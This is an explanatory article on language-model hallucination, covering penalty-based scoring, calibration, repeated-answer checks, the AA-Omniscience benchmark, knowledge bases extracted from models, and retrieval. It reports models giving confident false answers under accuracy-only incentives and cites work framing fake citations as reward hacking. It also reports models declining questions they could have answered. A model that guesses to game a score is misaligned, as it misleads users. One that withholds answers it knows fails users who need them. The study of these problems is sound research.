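A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence p is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A model should therefore answer only above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3, and above 90% if it is 9. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high.

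Whether this would be enough is disputed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but report no experiment that separates their effects. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that new scoring rules would mainly change which models developers release, and would change the training itself only where developers also train on the benchmark.

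*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further, arguing that transformers have no mechanism for detecting that information is missing, so incentives alone can't fix the problem. In its experiments, an external "Oracle" decided when a model could answer, and no false answers got through. This shows that an outside check can work, but not that models lack an internal signal. Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals for unfamiliar names, which is evidence against the claim that transformers have no such mechanism.

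But training with penalties can collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines how this happens and notes that other researchers have reported an "abstention trap". If a model declines every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it has no better attempt to learn from.

### Checking how probable the answer was

When a model does answer, a user can look at the probability it assigned to that answer. This works best with base models. Kalai and colleagues reprint a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

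The probability a model gives its answer is easier to interpret when the prompt is a bare list of pairs, because the answer is just a name. In ordinary sentences, a model can state the same fact in many ways, and the probability is split among them. But even with a bare list, the user can't tell from a low probability whether the model was unsure of the relation or of the object.

A high probability can also mislead. If a calibrated model gives "Koror" a probability of 0.6, about 40% of its answers with that probability will be wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right, in which case the share of wrong answers would be higher.

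### Asking more than once

A model with nothing stored about a question will often give a different answer each time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

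A common way to measure the disagreement is semantic entropy. One groups the answers by meaning, takes the share pₖ of answers in each group k, and calculates

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Three identical answers give 0, and three different ones give log 3, or about 1.1.

Repeated answers that agree only in part can also be informative. In the comments on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one user asked GPT-3 several times for the great-grandparents of US president Warren Harding. The answers included "Amos and Abigail Harding" and "Amos and Arvilla Harding". Amos Harding was actually the president's great-great-grandfather. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 had stored just enough to produce "Amos" and was guessing the rest.

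Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this check on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined if they weren't. The table gives percentages calculated from the published scores. The last column shows how often the model was right on the questions it answered.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered |
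|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with check | 61 | 9 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 53 |
| GPT-5, with check | 42 | 14 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| Grok 4, with check | 36 | 15 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with check | 34 | 20 | 63 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It may have helped Opus less because Opus had already declined a third of the questions, which probably included many where its answers would have varied. The check also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

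Agreement is a poor check when a model has a favorite wrong answer. Take the earlier example in which "Koror" has a probability of 0.6 and "Ngerulmud" 0.2. The chance that two independent answers agree is

Koror twice: 0.6² = 0.36

Ngerulmud twice: 0.2² = 0.04

If the user accepts only answers that agree, and the model rarely repeats any other name, about 90% of the accepted answers will be "Koror", compared with 60% without the check. Asking more than once reveals a guess when the model spreads its guesses over many options, as with birthdays. It is much less useful when a rare entity has a well-known neighbor, or when the relation has a common default answer. Kalai and colleagues did not break their results down by popularity, so their test doesn't show how often this happens.

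### Asking the model how sure it is

Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and others, who found in 2022 that a model's replies and its internal activity both carry information about whether it is right. The useful question is whether a model acts on this information when mistakes have serious consequences.

The 2026 study tested this by stating the scoring rule in each question. All four models declined more often when the penalty was higher. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 just because the question mentioned the penalty. But with a penalty of 3, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score also puts a limit on how reliable their answers were. If c is the number of right answers and i the number of wrong ones, then

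c − 3i < 0, so c / (c + i) < 75%.

The models were instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, but fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold was 90%, and fewer than 90% of their answers were right.

Models can also be too cautious. Instructing Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so some of the answers it normally withheld would have been right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests stated scoring rules on open models, distinguishes between declining often and declining on the right questions.

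Recognizing its limits can be easier for a model that knows very little. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough.

An entity's popularity is a separate signal that a user can check before asking a question. It is most useful when a model confidently gives the same answer every time, because neither the answer's probability nor the agreement between repeated answers will then show that the model may be guessing. But popularity is a weak guide to whether the model knows any single fact, even one about a famous person.

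### Accuracy and hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures a model's factual knowledge separately from how often it answers when it shouldn't. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, such as which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Models answer without documents or tools, and the prompt includes the advice that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A bare few-shot list contains no such advice, so a model that declines to answer on this benchmark may still guess when given such a list.

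A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The three main scores are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it doesn't get right.

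When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table shows what four models' scores mean per 100 questions. Its third column combines partial answers and questions not attempted. The calculation uses the rates in the paper and in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

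| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. But a low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered less often. Leaving aside partial answers, it was right in 16 of the 38 cases where it answered (42%), about the same as GPT-5's 39 of 88 (44%).

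A model can even get a higher hallucination rate by learning more. Suppose Haiku learned the answers to 40 of the 62 questions it had not answered fully, and nothing else changed. It would now get 56 right and still get 22 wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 26% to

22 / (100 − 56) = 50%.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. A model's accuracy rises when it stores and recalls more facts, whereas its hallucination rate falls when it declines more of the questions it would get wrong.

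In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the two versions aren't directly comparable. At the start of November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score, as the index is now called (54). The change of questions can't explain the rise in the best net score from 4.8 at launch, since it made the benchmark harder. Leaked questions probably don't explain it either, because models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones.

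The published figures imply some others that the list of leaders doesn't give. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22% wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. When these models answered, Claude Fable 5.1 was therefore right about 76% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93%. Gemini 4 Argon can't have got more than about half of the questions right, because its net score ranked no higher than third.

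Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 − 5L. Fable scores higher only if L is less than about 0.5. For a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, Fable is the better choice. For a database whose entries nobody will check, the appropriate penalty is probably higher than 0.5, and Carbon is better even though it leaves more entries blank.

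## What goes wrong when these answers feed another task?

People more often want a language model to give an answer for every row of a list than to name a single capital, and they then use each answer as a fact in a database, table or argument. The clearest case is filling gaps in a knowledge base, a database of fact triples such as Wikidata. Each gap has the same form as the last line of a few-shot prompt, with a subject, a relation and a missing object.

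### Crawling a model for facts

In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) extracted small knowledge bases from GPT-3 with few-shot prompts. They started from a single entity, such as Alan Turing. One prompt, with seven solved examples, made GPT-3 list relations that apply to him, such as "educated at". A second prompt, with eight examples, made it give the objects for each relation. Those objects then became the subjects of a second round.

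The test of the method used 100 starting entities in 25 categories. Half came from the 1,000 best-documented entities in their category and half from the whole category. In the basic version, 54.6% of the facts were right after one round and 43.4% after two. Mistakes can multiply in the crawl because a wrong object in the first round becomes a subject in the second.

To make GPT-3 more cautious, Cohen and colleagues wrote a prompt with ten examples, five of them answered "Don't know". They chose those five by asking GPT-3 questions that Wikidata could answer and picking ones it got wrong. For example, GPT-3 gave a false birthplace for the footballer Ferydoon Zandi, so the prompt gives "Don't know" as the answer for his birthplace. The full method also asks each question in several wordings and keeps an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produce it.

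The table shows the results after one round for 20 entities that the team used to develop the method. The last column is estimated from the other two.

| Prompt | Share right | Right facts per entity | Wrong facts per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "Don't know" examples | 77.5% | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Half "Don't know" examples | 82.9% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Full method | 88.3% | 13.0 | 1.7 |

The "Don't know" examples removed about 1.5 wrong facts per entity, but also 2.3 correct ones, so GPT-3 was answering "Don't know" to some questions it could have answered correctly. Asking each question in several wordings recovered the correct facts. On the 100 test entities, the full method raised the share of correct facts from 54.6% to 83.3%. On another 20 entities that nearly everyone has heard of, such as Aristotle and Canada, the share was 91.5%, so letting GPT-3 answer "Don't know" did not remove the gap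 between famous and ordinary entities.

### Filling the gaps in a table

In a crawl, the model chooses which relations to list, but filling the gaps in a table requires particular values, even for obscure rows. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) estimated how many of Wikidata's missing values GPT models could supply. They first tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on random facts already in Wikidata, mostly about little-known subjects. On average across relations, the share of correct answers ranged from 28% to 53% depending on the model, far below the team's 90% target.

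They then kept only the answers to which GPT-3 gave a high probability, using facts already in Wikidata to set a separate threshold for each relation. They had people check 800 of the new values with web searches. On the 16 relations where it did best, GPT-3 could fill 27 million of 47 million gaps, and about 90% of the new values were right or probably right. The table shows eight of those relations.

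| Relation | Values GPT-3 could add | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a written work | 18.2 million | 92% |
| Language a person speaks | 4.1 million | 92% |
| Native language | 3.9 million | 82% |
| Continent | 551,000 | 88% |
| Named after | 105,000 | 64% |
| Country of origin | 66,000 | 30% |
| Owner | 25,000 | 24% |
| Capital | 107 | 14% |

The overall accuracy of 90% mostly reflects answers about languages, because the first three relations supply 96% of the new values. Veseli and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 often guesses a person's native language from the name alone. Across the other 13 relations, 79% of the values are right. Even at 90% accuracy, adding the new values to Wikidata would introduce 2.7 million false statements.

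The figure for capitals is the most worrying. The thresholds were supposed to ensure that at least 75% of the answers were right, and they did for facts already in Wikidata, but only 14% of the answers for missing capitals were right. The annotators checked only about 50 values per relation on average, but chance can't explain a difference that large. A more likely reason is that people write less about the places with no recorded capital. Some of these places may not have a capital at all, in which case every answer is wrong.

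Anyone who fills a table this way faces the same problem, because they can test the model only on complete rows, and those tend to describe better-known subjects. "Don't know" examples were not a reliable fix either. With them, the share of native languages that Veseli and colleagues could recover at 95% precision rose from 22% to 56%, but the share of spoken languages they could recover at 90% precision fell from 47% to 4%.

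Wrong values can also distort the statistics that people calculate from a completed table. Suppose a table has no birthplace for 10,000 people, 5% of whom were born in London. A model has stored the birthplaces of 6,000 of them, a typical mix, and answers "London" for half of the other 4,000. The completed table then lists

0.05 × 6,000 + 2,000 = 2,300 people

as born in London, or 23% instead of 5%. These numbers are invented, but the preference for a few default answers is real, as BERT's guesses showed. If the errors were spread evenly over many cities, they would do much less damage to the totals.

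### When the answer doesn't fit the database

LM-KBC, a yearly contest that began in 2022, tests how well language models can build a knowledge base. Entrants receive a subject and a relation and must produce every correct object, of which there may be several or none. In 2023, they also had to link each object to its Wikidata entry. The fourth edition was in 2025, and *REAP* (2026), which presents a method for the same kind of task, cites a related 2026 contest.

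*Limits of Zero-shot Probing on Object Prediction* (Ghosh, 2023) describes a competition entry that gave GPT-4 a short instruction and an empty list to fill, with no solved examples. It scored 0.608 on the hidden test set, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The winner, which used examples, scored about 0.09 higher. On the development questions, scores ranged from about 0.95 for Nobel Prizes to 0.31 for people's professions and employers. GPT-4 also gave the wrong number of children in nearly half of cases, and half of those answers were off by one.

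Some errors came from how a relation was worded or defined. GPT-4 scored 0.449 when asked what "parts" a chemical compound has, and 0.951 when asked for its "elements". It evidently had the chemical knowledge, but the first wording did not make clear which kind of part the database lists. For professions, GPT-4 answered "actor" where Wikidata also lists "film actor" and "television actor". For a company's parent organization, it often gave an owner that Wikidata records under a different relation.

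Linking a model's correct answer to the database can introduce an error. When a river shared its name with a city, Ghosh's program sometimes linked the answer to the city. Fixing such problems and cleaning up the lists raised the average score from 0.508 to 0.630.

The contest scores both "unknown" and "none" as an empty list. Ghosh noticed that GPT-4 distinguishes between them, and a database should too. If a table leaves the same blank for a person without children and a person whose children the model can't name, a later user may conclude that the second person has no children.

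### Knowledge bases with millions of entries

The first version of GPTKB, the largest project of this kind, appeared in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The program asks a model to list all the facts it can about the engineer Vannevar Bush as triples, then repeats the request for every named entity in the answers. The prompt contains instructions instead of solved examples, but the facts come from the same stored knowledge as few-shot answers.

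*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which used a stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the third.

| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75.5% | 19.5% |
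| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% | 2.0% |

For the first two versions, a program compared 1,000 random triples with web search results. For the third, a person checked 200 triples, and an automatic check of 1,000 gave a similar result, with 92.8% true. Most of the triples that are neither true nor false in the table are plausible but unconfirmed. In the first version, plausible but unconfirmed triples made up 61% of the total.

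The improvement is large, but the model selected both the entities and the facts, so users cannot infer from the 94.5% how well GPT-5.1 would do on a fixed list of obscure subjects.

The third version also fixed a problem with names. The earlier versions identified entities mostly by name, so the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* could end up as one entity. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity a short description and includes it in the prompt. Without this step, the same crawl would have merged about 132,000 entities with others of the same name and listed 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, while the true number is 21.

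A knowledge base built this way can also give different answers depending on the direction of the query. The first GPTKB had 318,000 triples stating that one person is the spouse of another, but only 8,000 of them had a matching triple in the other direction. A user may find the husband by looking up the wife, but find nothing or another name when looking up the husband. This resembles the reversal curse, but here the gap stays in the database.

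Some models may never finish a crawl. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) restricted the topic to ancient Babylon. GPT-4.1-mini stopped by itself after about three hours, with some 1,700 entities and 12,000 triples. Llama 4 Scout was still running after 96 hours, with 440,000 entities and 2.5 million triples, most of them made up. One of its entities was the central bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Each invented or irrelevant entity becomes a new subject, and a model that seldom returns an empty list will produce more facts about it, which introduce more entities.

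### What a check on famous entities misses

Before using a model's answers, a careful user will probably check some of them, and it is easiest to check the famous entries. The popularity figures for DeepSeek V3.2 in the section on accuracy show how far this can mislead. Its precision was 0.512 for rare entities, 0.510 for the middle group and 0.630 for popular ones. In the collection of 10,000 Wikipedia subjects from which Giordano and Razniewski drew these groups for *Beyond Questions*, 62% of the entities were rare, 33% were in the middle group and 5% were popular. If a list has the same mix and the model gives equally many statements about each entity, its average precision is

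0.62 × 0.512 + 0.33 × 0.510 + 0.05 × 0.630 = 0.517.

A user who checked only popular entities would estimate that 63.0% of statements are supported. They would expect 370 of 1,000 statements to lack support, but the actual number would be 483.

Not all of these 483 would be false, because the reference texts don't settle every statement. In the benchmark's main test, the texts supported 55% of DeepSeek's statements, contradicted 14%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 31%. The search for relevant passages also fails to find support for some true statements.

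For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 0.755, compared with 0.792 for popular entities, so a check on famous names would mislead much less. But both models could choose which facts to state, and the gap can be far wider with fixed questions, as it was for GPT-4 on the film questions. A user can avoid the problem by drawing the sample at random from the list, though the rare entries will take longer to check.

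### Conclusions that need several facts

Errors also add up when an argument combines several answers. Suppose someone asks whether the architect of a village church lived to see it open. A model needs to recall who the architect was, when the architect died and when the church opened. About 75% of the triples in GPTKB v1.5 were true. If each of the three facts is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right in

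0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42% of cases.

Most such conclusions would rest on at least one false fact. With GPTKB 2.0's figure of 94.5%, all three facts would be right 84% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each fact would need to be right 96.5% of the time.

A model's errors on facts about one obscure church are unlikely to be fully independent. If the model has read a good article about the church, it may get all three facts right, and if it has read nothing, it may get all three wrong. The chance that all three are right ranges from 25%, if the errors never coincide, to 75%, if they always occur together. In this example, the date of death also depends on the architect's name. A model that names the wrong architect will look up the wrong person's death, so it may recall that date correctly and still be wrong about the church.

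The final answer can hide these failures. The question about the architect has only two possible answers, so a model with a false fact may still be right by luck. If luck helps half the time, the share of right answers is

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%.

Someone who checks only the final answers would see a success rate of 71%, but the facts behind the answer are all correct in only 42% of cases.

### Why the errors are hard to spot

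A false answer usually has the right type and format. In an example from *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 names Bruce Goff as the architect of the Donald L. Conner House and places the house in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference text contradicts both statements. But Goff was a real architect who did design a house in Norman, so each error makes the other more plausible. A program that checks whether the architect is a person and the location is a town would accept both. GPTKB v1.5 forces the model's output into the format of a triple, so a well-formed entry is no evidence that the model had stored the fact.

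The answers most likely to be wrong often have no source to check them against. GPT-5-mini wrote the encyclopedia *LLMpedia* from memory in rounds, taking the subjects for each round from links in the previous round's articles. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, Wikipedia had too little information to confirm or refute 14% of the claims in second-round articles and 43% in sixth-round articles. The share it contradicted stayed at about 1%.

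Saeed and Razniewski, who built LLMpedia, conclude that the evidence runs out while the model stays about as reliable as before, because about 97% of the claims Wikipedia could settle were right even in the sixth round. That may be correct, but it assumes that the claims Wikipedia couldn't settle are about as accurate. In the sixth round, Wikipedia supported 56% of the claims and contradicted 1%, so the share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. When little has been written about a subject, a checker has less evidence to use and the model had less to learn from.

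About 37% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata. Web searches could confirm that 90.5% of those exist, compared with 96% of its entities overall. The gap is modest, but confirming that an entity exists is much easier than confirming its founding year or owner.

A second model is not a fully independent check. The GPTKB website lets users compare what different models output about the same person. For Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both a GPT model and a Llama model give a wrong birth date. This is a single case, but models probably share many gaps because different text collections tend to cover the same facts, and they may fill a gap with the same common name.

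Running the same model again exposes some of the unstable entries. Giordano and Razniewski repeated their Babylon crawl ten times and measured the overlap in entity names between runs, where 1 would mean identical lists. The overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities but 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata. Part of the variation is harmless, since two runs may use different names for the same temple. A user who keeps only what several runs agree on will therefore lose some true facts about rare entities along with the invented ones.

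Most users of a finished table can't repeat these checks, because they see only the answers. GPTKB 2.0, for instance, doesn't attach sources to its triples. Once a program copies "Koror" into a column of capitals, any sign of the model's uncertainty is lost, and Palau's entry looks as certain as Germany's.

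## Does looking things up solve the problem?

A program that fills a column of capitals can use retrieval instead of relying on what the model has stored. Retrieval works well for rare entities if it finds the right document, but that document is often harder to find when the entity is rare.

### How retrieval works

To look things up for a model, a program cuts a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, into short passages in advance. When someone asks a question, such as "What is the capital of Palau?", a component called the retriever scores each passage by how well it matches the question. The program puts the best passages in the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. If one of them includes the fact that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau, the model doesn't need to have stored it.

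BM25, a standard word-matching method, looks for the question's words in each passage and gives rare words more weight. The weight of a word is roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that "capital" appears in one million of 20 million passages and "Palau" in 4,000. The weights are then

capital: log 20 ≈ 3.0

Palau: log 5,000 ≈ 8.5

so the name counts almost three times as much as the relation.

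A dense retriever instead uses neural networks to turn the question q and each passage p into vectors. The score is typically their dot product, which is high when the vectors point in similar directions:

score(q, p) = E(q) · E(p)

Retrieval that compares vectors can find a passage that says "seat of government" when the question says "capital". But it depends on a neural network producing a useful vector for the entity's name, which is harder if the name was rare in the network's training text.

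### The early case for retrieval

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues gave models the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph for each PopQA question. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better with paragraphs from Contriever, a dense retriever, than GPT-3 did alone. Contriever's paragraphs also raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 points overall. But on questions about popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without them.

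Separating the paragraphs that contained a correct answer from those that didn't shows why. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy for each group, calculated from the published results.

| Paragraph from Contriever | Share of questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a correct answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Does not contain one | 58% | 22% | 10% |

Retrieving a useless paragraph cut GPT-3's accuracy by more than half, so the model often got questions wrong that it could answer correctly without retrieval. Overall, retrieval changed 17% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong.

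In the same results, retrieval failed more often on the questions GPT-3 couldn't answer alone. Contriever found a paragraph with a correct answer for only 31% of them, compared with 63% of the questions GPT-3 could answer. Part of this difference may come from common answers such as "United States", which are easy to guess and turn up in many paragraphs.

Kandpal and colleagues tested what happens when the search always succeeds. They gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words around the answer on the right Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, which the models then answered more accurately than common ones. Human annotators had shown the same pattern, probably because questions about rare facts tend to be simple when the text is available.

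They then replaced the chosen text with the three best paragraphs from BM25. The models still did better at every level of rarity than they did without retrieval, and accuracy again improved most on rare facts. BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the answer when the fact was rare. Each few-shot example in these prompts also came with retrieved paragraphs, at least one of which contained the example's answer, to get the models to use the text.

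### Retrieving only for rare subjects

Since retrieval helped with rare subjects and could hurt with popular ones, Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule called Adaptive Retrieval. For a subject s and a relation r, the program retrieves only if

popularity(s) < τᵣ

where popularity is the number of monthly page views and τᵣ is a threshold for that relation. They set each threshold by trying different values on questions with known answers and keeping the most accurate one. For "director", the program might look up an obscure film but let the model answer alone about *Titanic*.

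The best version reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with GenRead, a method in which the model writes its own background passage before answering. GenRead draws on the model's stored knowledge, as thinking does, and helped GPT-3 mainly with questions about popular subjects.

Adaptive Retrieval also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3, because prompts without a retrieved paragraph are shorter. On EntityQuestions, a test with fewer popular subjects, it saved only 15%, with about the same accuracy as retrieving every time. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they had stored so few facts that they needed retrieval for almost every question.

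Even a perfect rule for choosing between GPT-3 alone and GPT-3 with Contriever's paragraph would have reached only 51% accuracy, since both were wrong on the other 49% of questions. Doing better would have required better paragraphs or a model that used them better.

### Retrievers struggle with rare entities too

Sciavolino and others introduced EntityQuestions in 2021 and found that dense retrievers did worse than BM25 on rare entities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, found the same for newer dense retrievers on PopQA. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top ten passages contained a correct answer. Rare entities are those with a frequency of 10 to 100, and frequent entities are those above 10,000.

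| Retriever | Rare | Middle | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

NV-Embed, which builds on a larger language model, succeeds 90% of the time for frequent entities but only 55% of the time for rare ones. BM25 does best on rare entities, probably because a rare name appears in few passages, most of them about the right subject. A famous name appears in many passages that don't state the fact.

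RPDR is Contriever with extra training on 22,000 questions about rare entities, which the team generated from Wikidata. They kept only questions that a second model could reconstruct from their vectors, on the theory that these are easier to learn. Training on randomly chosen questions about rare entities instead raised Contriever's score from 52.3% to 66.8%, about two thirds of RPDR's gain. The team also wrote the training questions in much the same way as PopQA's, which may have helped. RPDR's gain for rare entities was only about half as large on EntityQuestions.

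A dense retriever can therefore learn to handle rare entities better. RPDR still handled unusual spellings poorly, such as the name of the footballer Ernő Noskó, and sending suitable questions to BM25 instead improved the results further.

An entity can also be hard to find for reasons other than rarity. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for "blind spots", entities that a dense retriever misses even when they are relevant. They used related entities from Wikidata as queries. For example, "Romanesque architecture" should bring up a church called St. Martin's that was built in that style. The retriever had to rank the opening paragraph about the church in the top 50 of 800, with unrelated paragraphs as competition. Contriever managed this about 11% of the time on average, while random ranking would succeed

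50 / 800 = 6% of the time.

This test is much harder than answering a question that names the church, so it doesn't show that Contriever fails on nine out of ten factual questions. The result matters more when someone wants a list of Romanesque churches without knowing their names. Taghavi and colleagues could predict many of the blind spots from the entities' vectors alone, and adding background text about those entities to the documents improved the search results. They did not compare popular and rare entities.

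### Missing pages, shared names and too much evidence

A retriever can only find documents that are in its collection. Fewer than one in ten of the rivers in Wikidata have an English Wikipedia page, so a program that searches only Wikipedia will find at most a passing mention of most of the others. A web search covers more, but some facts about obscure places have never been published online.

Shared names can also mislead a search. If a row says only "Colorado River" but means a different river from the one in the United States, the search will probably still return a page about the American one, and the model will fill in the wrong length. This mistake is harder to spot than an invented length because the number comes from a real source. Adding the country to the query would usually prevent the mistake, if the table has a column for it.

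Fetching more documents isn't always better either. Braslavski and colleagues used a small model to check the RiDiC descriptions. When they gave it extra Wikipedia pages, Llama's scores for rare entities rose by 3 to 5 points, but GPT-5's scores for popular entities fell by 8 to 12 points.

Adding pages cut GPT-5's score for descriptions of rivers in Chinese from 0.38 to 0.20. A likely reason is that the checker was given only the five paragraphs that best matched each statement, so a paragraph from a new page could push out the one that showed whether the statement was true. The same thing could happen to a model answering a question, since it is also given only the highest-ranked passages.

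### How much does search help newer models?

Newer models can search the web themselves, read the results and search again. This nearly solves the problem for short questions with a single answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's answers may be wrong, so this score leaves little room for improvement. Without search, GPT-5 scored 49% in the test by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, though the settings may have differed.

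*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google benchmark with harder questions that tests stored knowledge and search separately. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions with answers in Wikipedia, and five open models had failed all of them. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, many of them about rare entities or requiring several facts, and every model uses the same search engine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 15 models as of December 2025.

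| Model | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |

The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much search adds. But they show that a model can be good at searching without having stored many facts. o4-mini did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions, although it answered only a third as many of the closed-book ones. The two scores have a correlation of about 0.5 across all 15 models, but only about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, which leads on both.

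HalluHard compares the same models with and without search, on longer answers. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more in the same conversation. In the first three areas, models must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging program opens the source, and the claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the whole response fails if it uses a software package or function that doesn't exist. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

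| Area | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5 alone | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

Search cut the average failure rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking, and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. But failures rose by 2 to 3 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on programming. These figures are based on about 1,500 claims and 600 responses, so both increases could be due to chance, but they suggest that search brought no clear benefit there.

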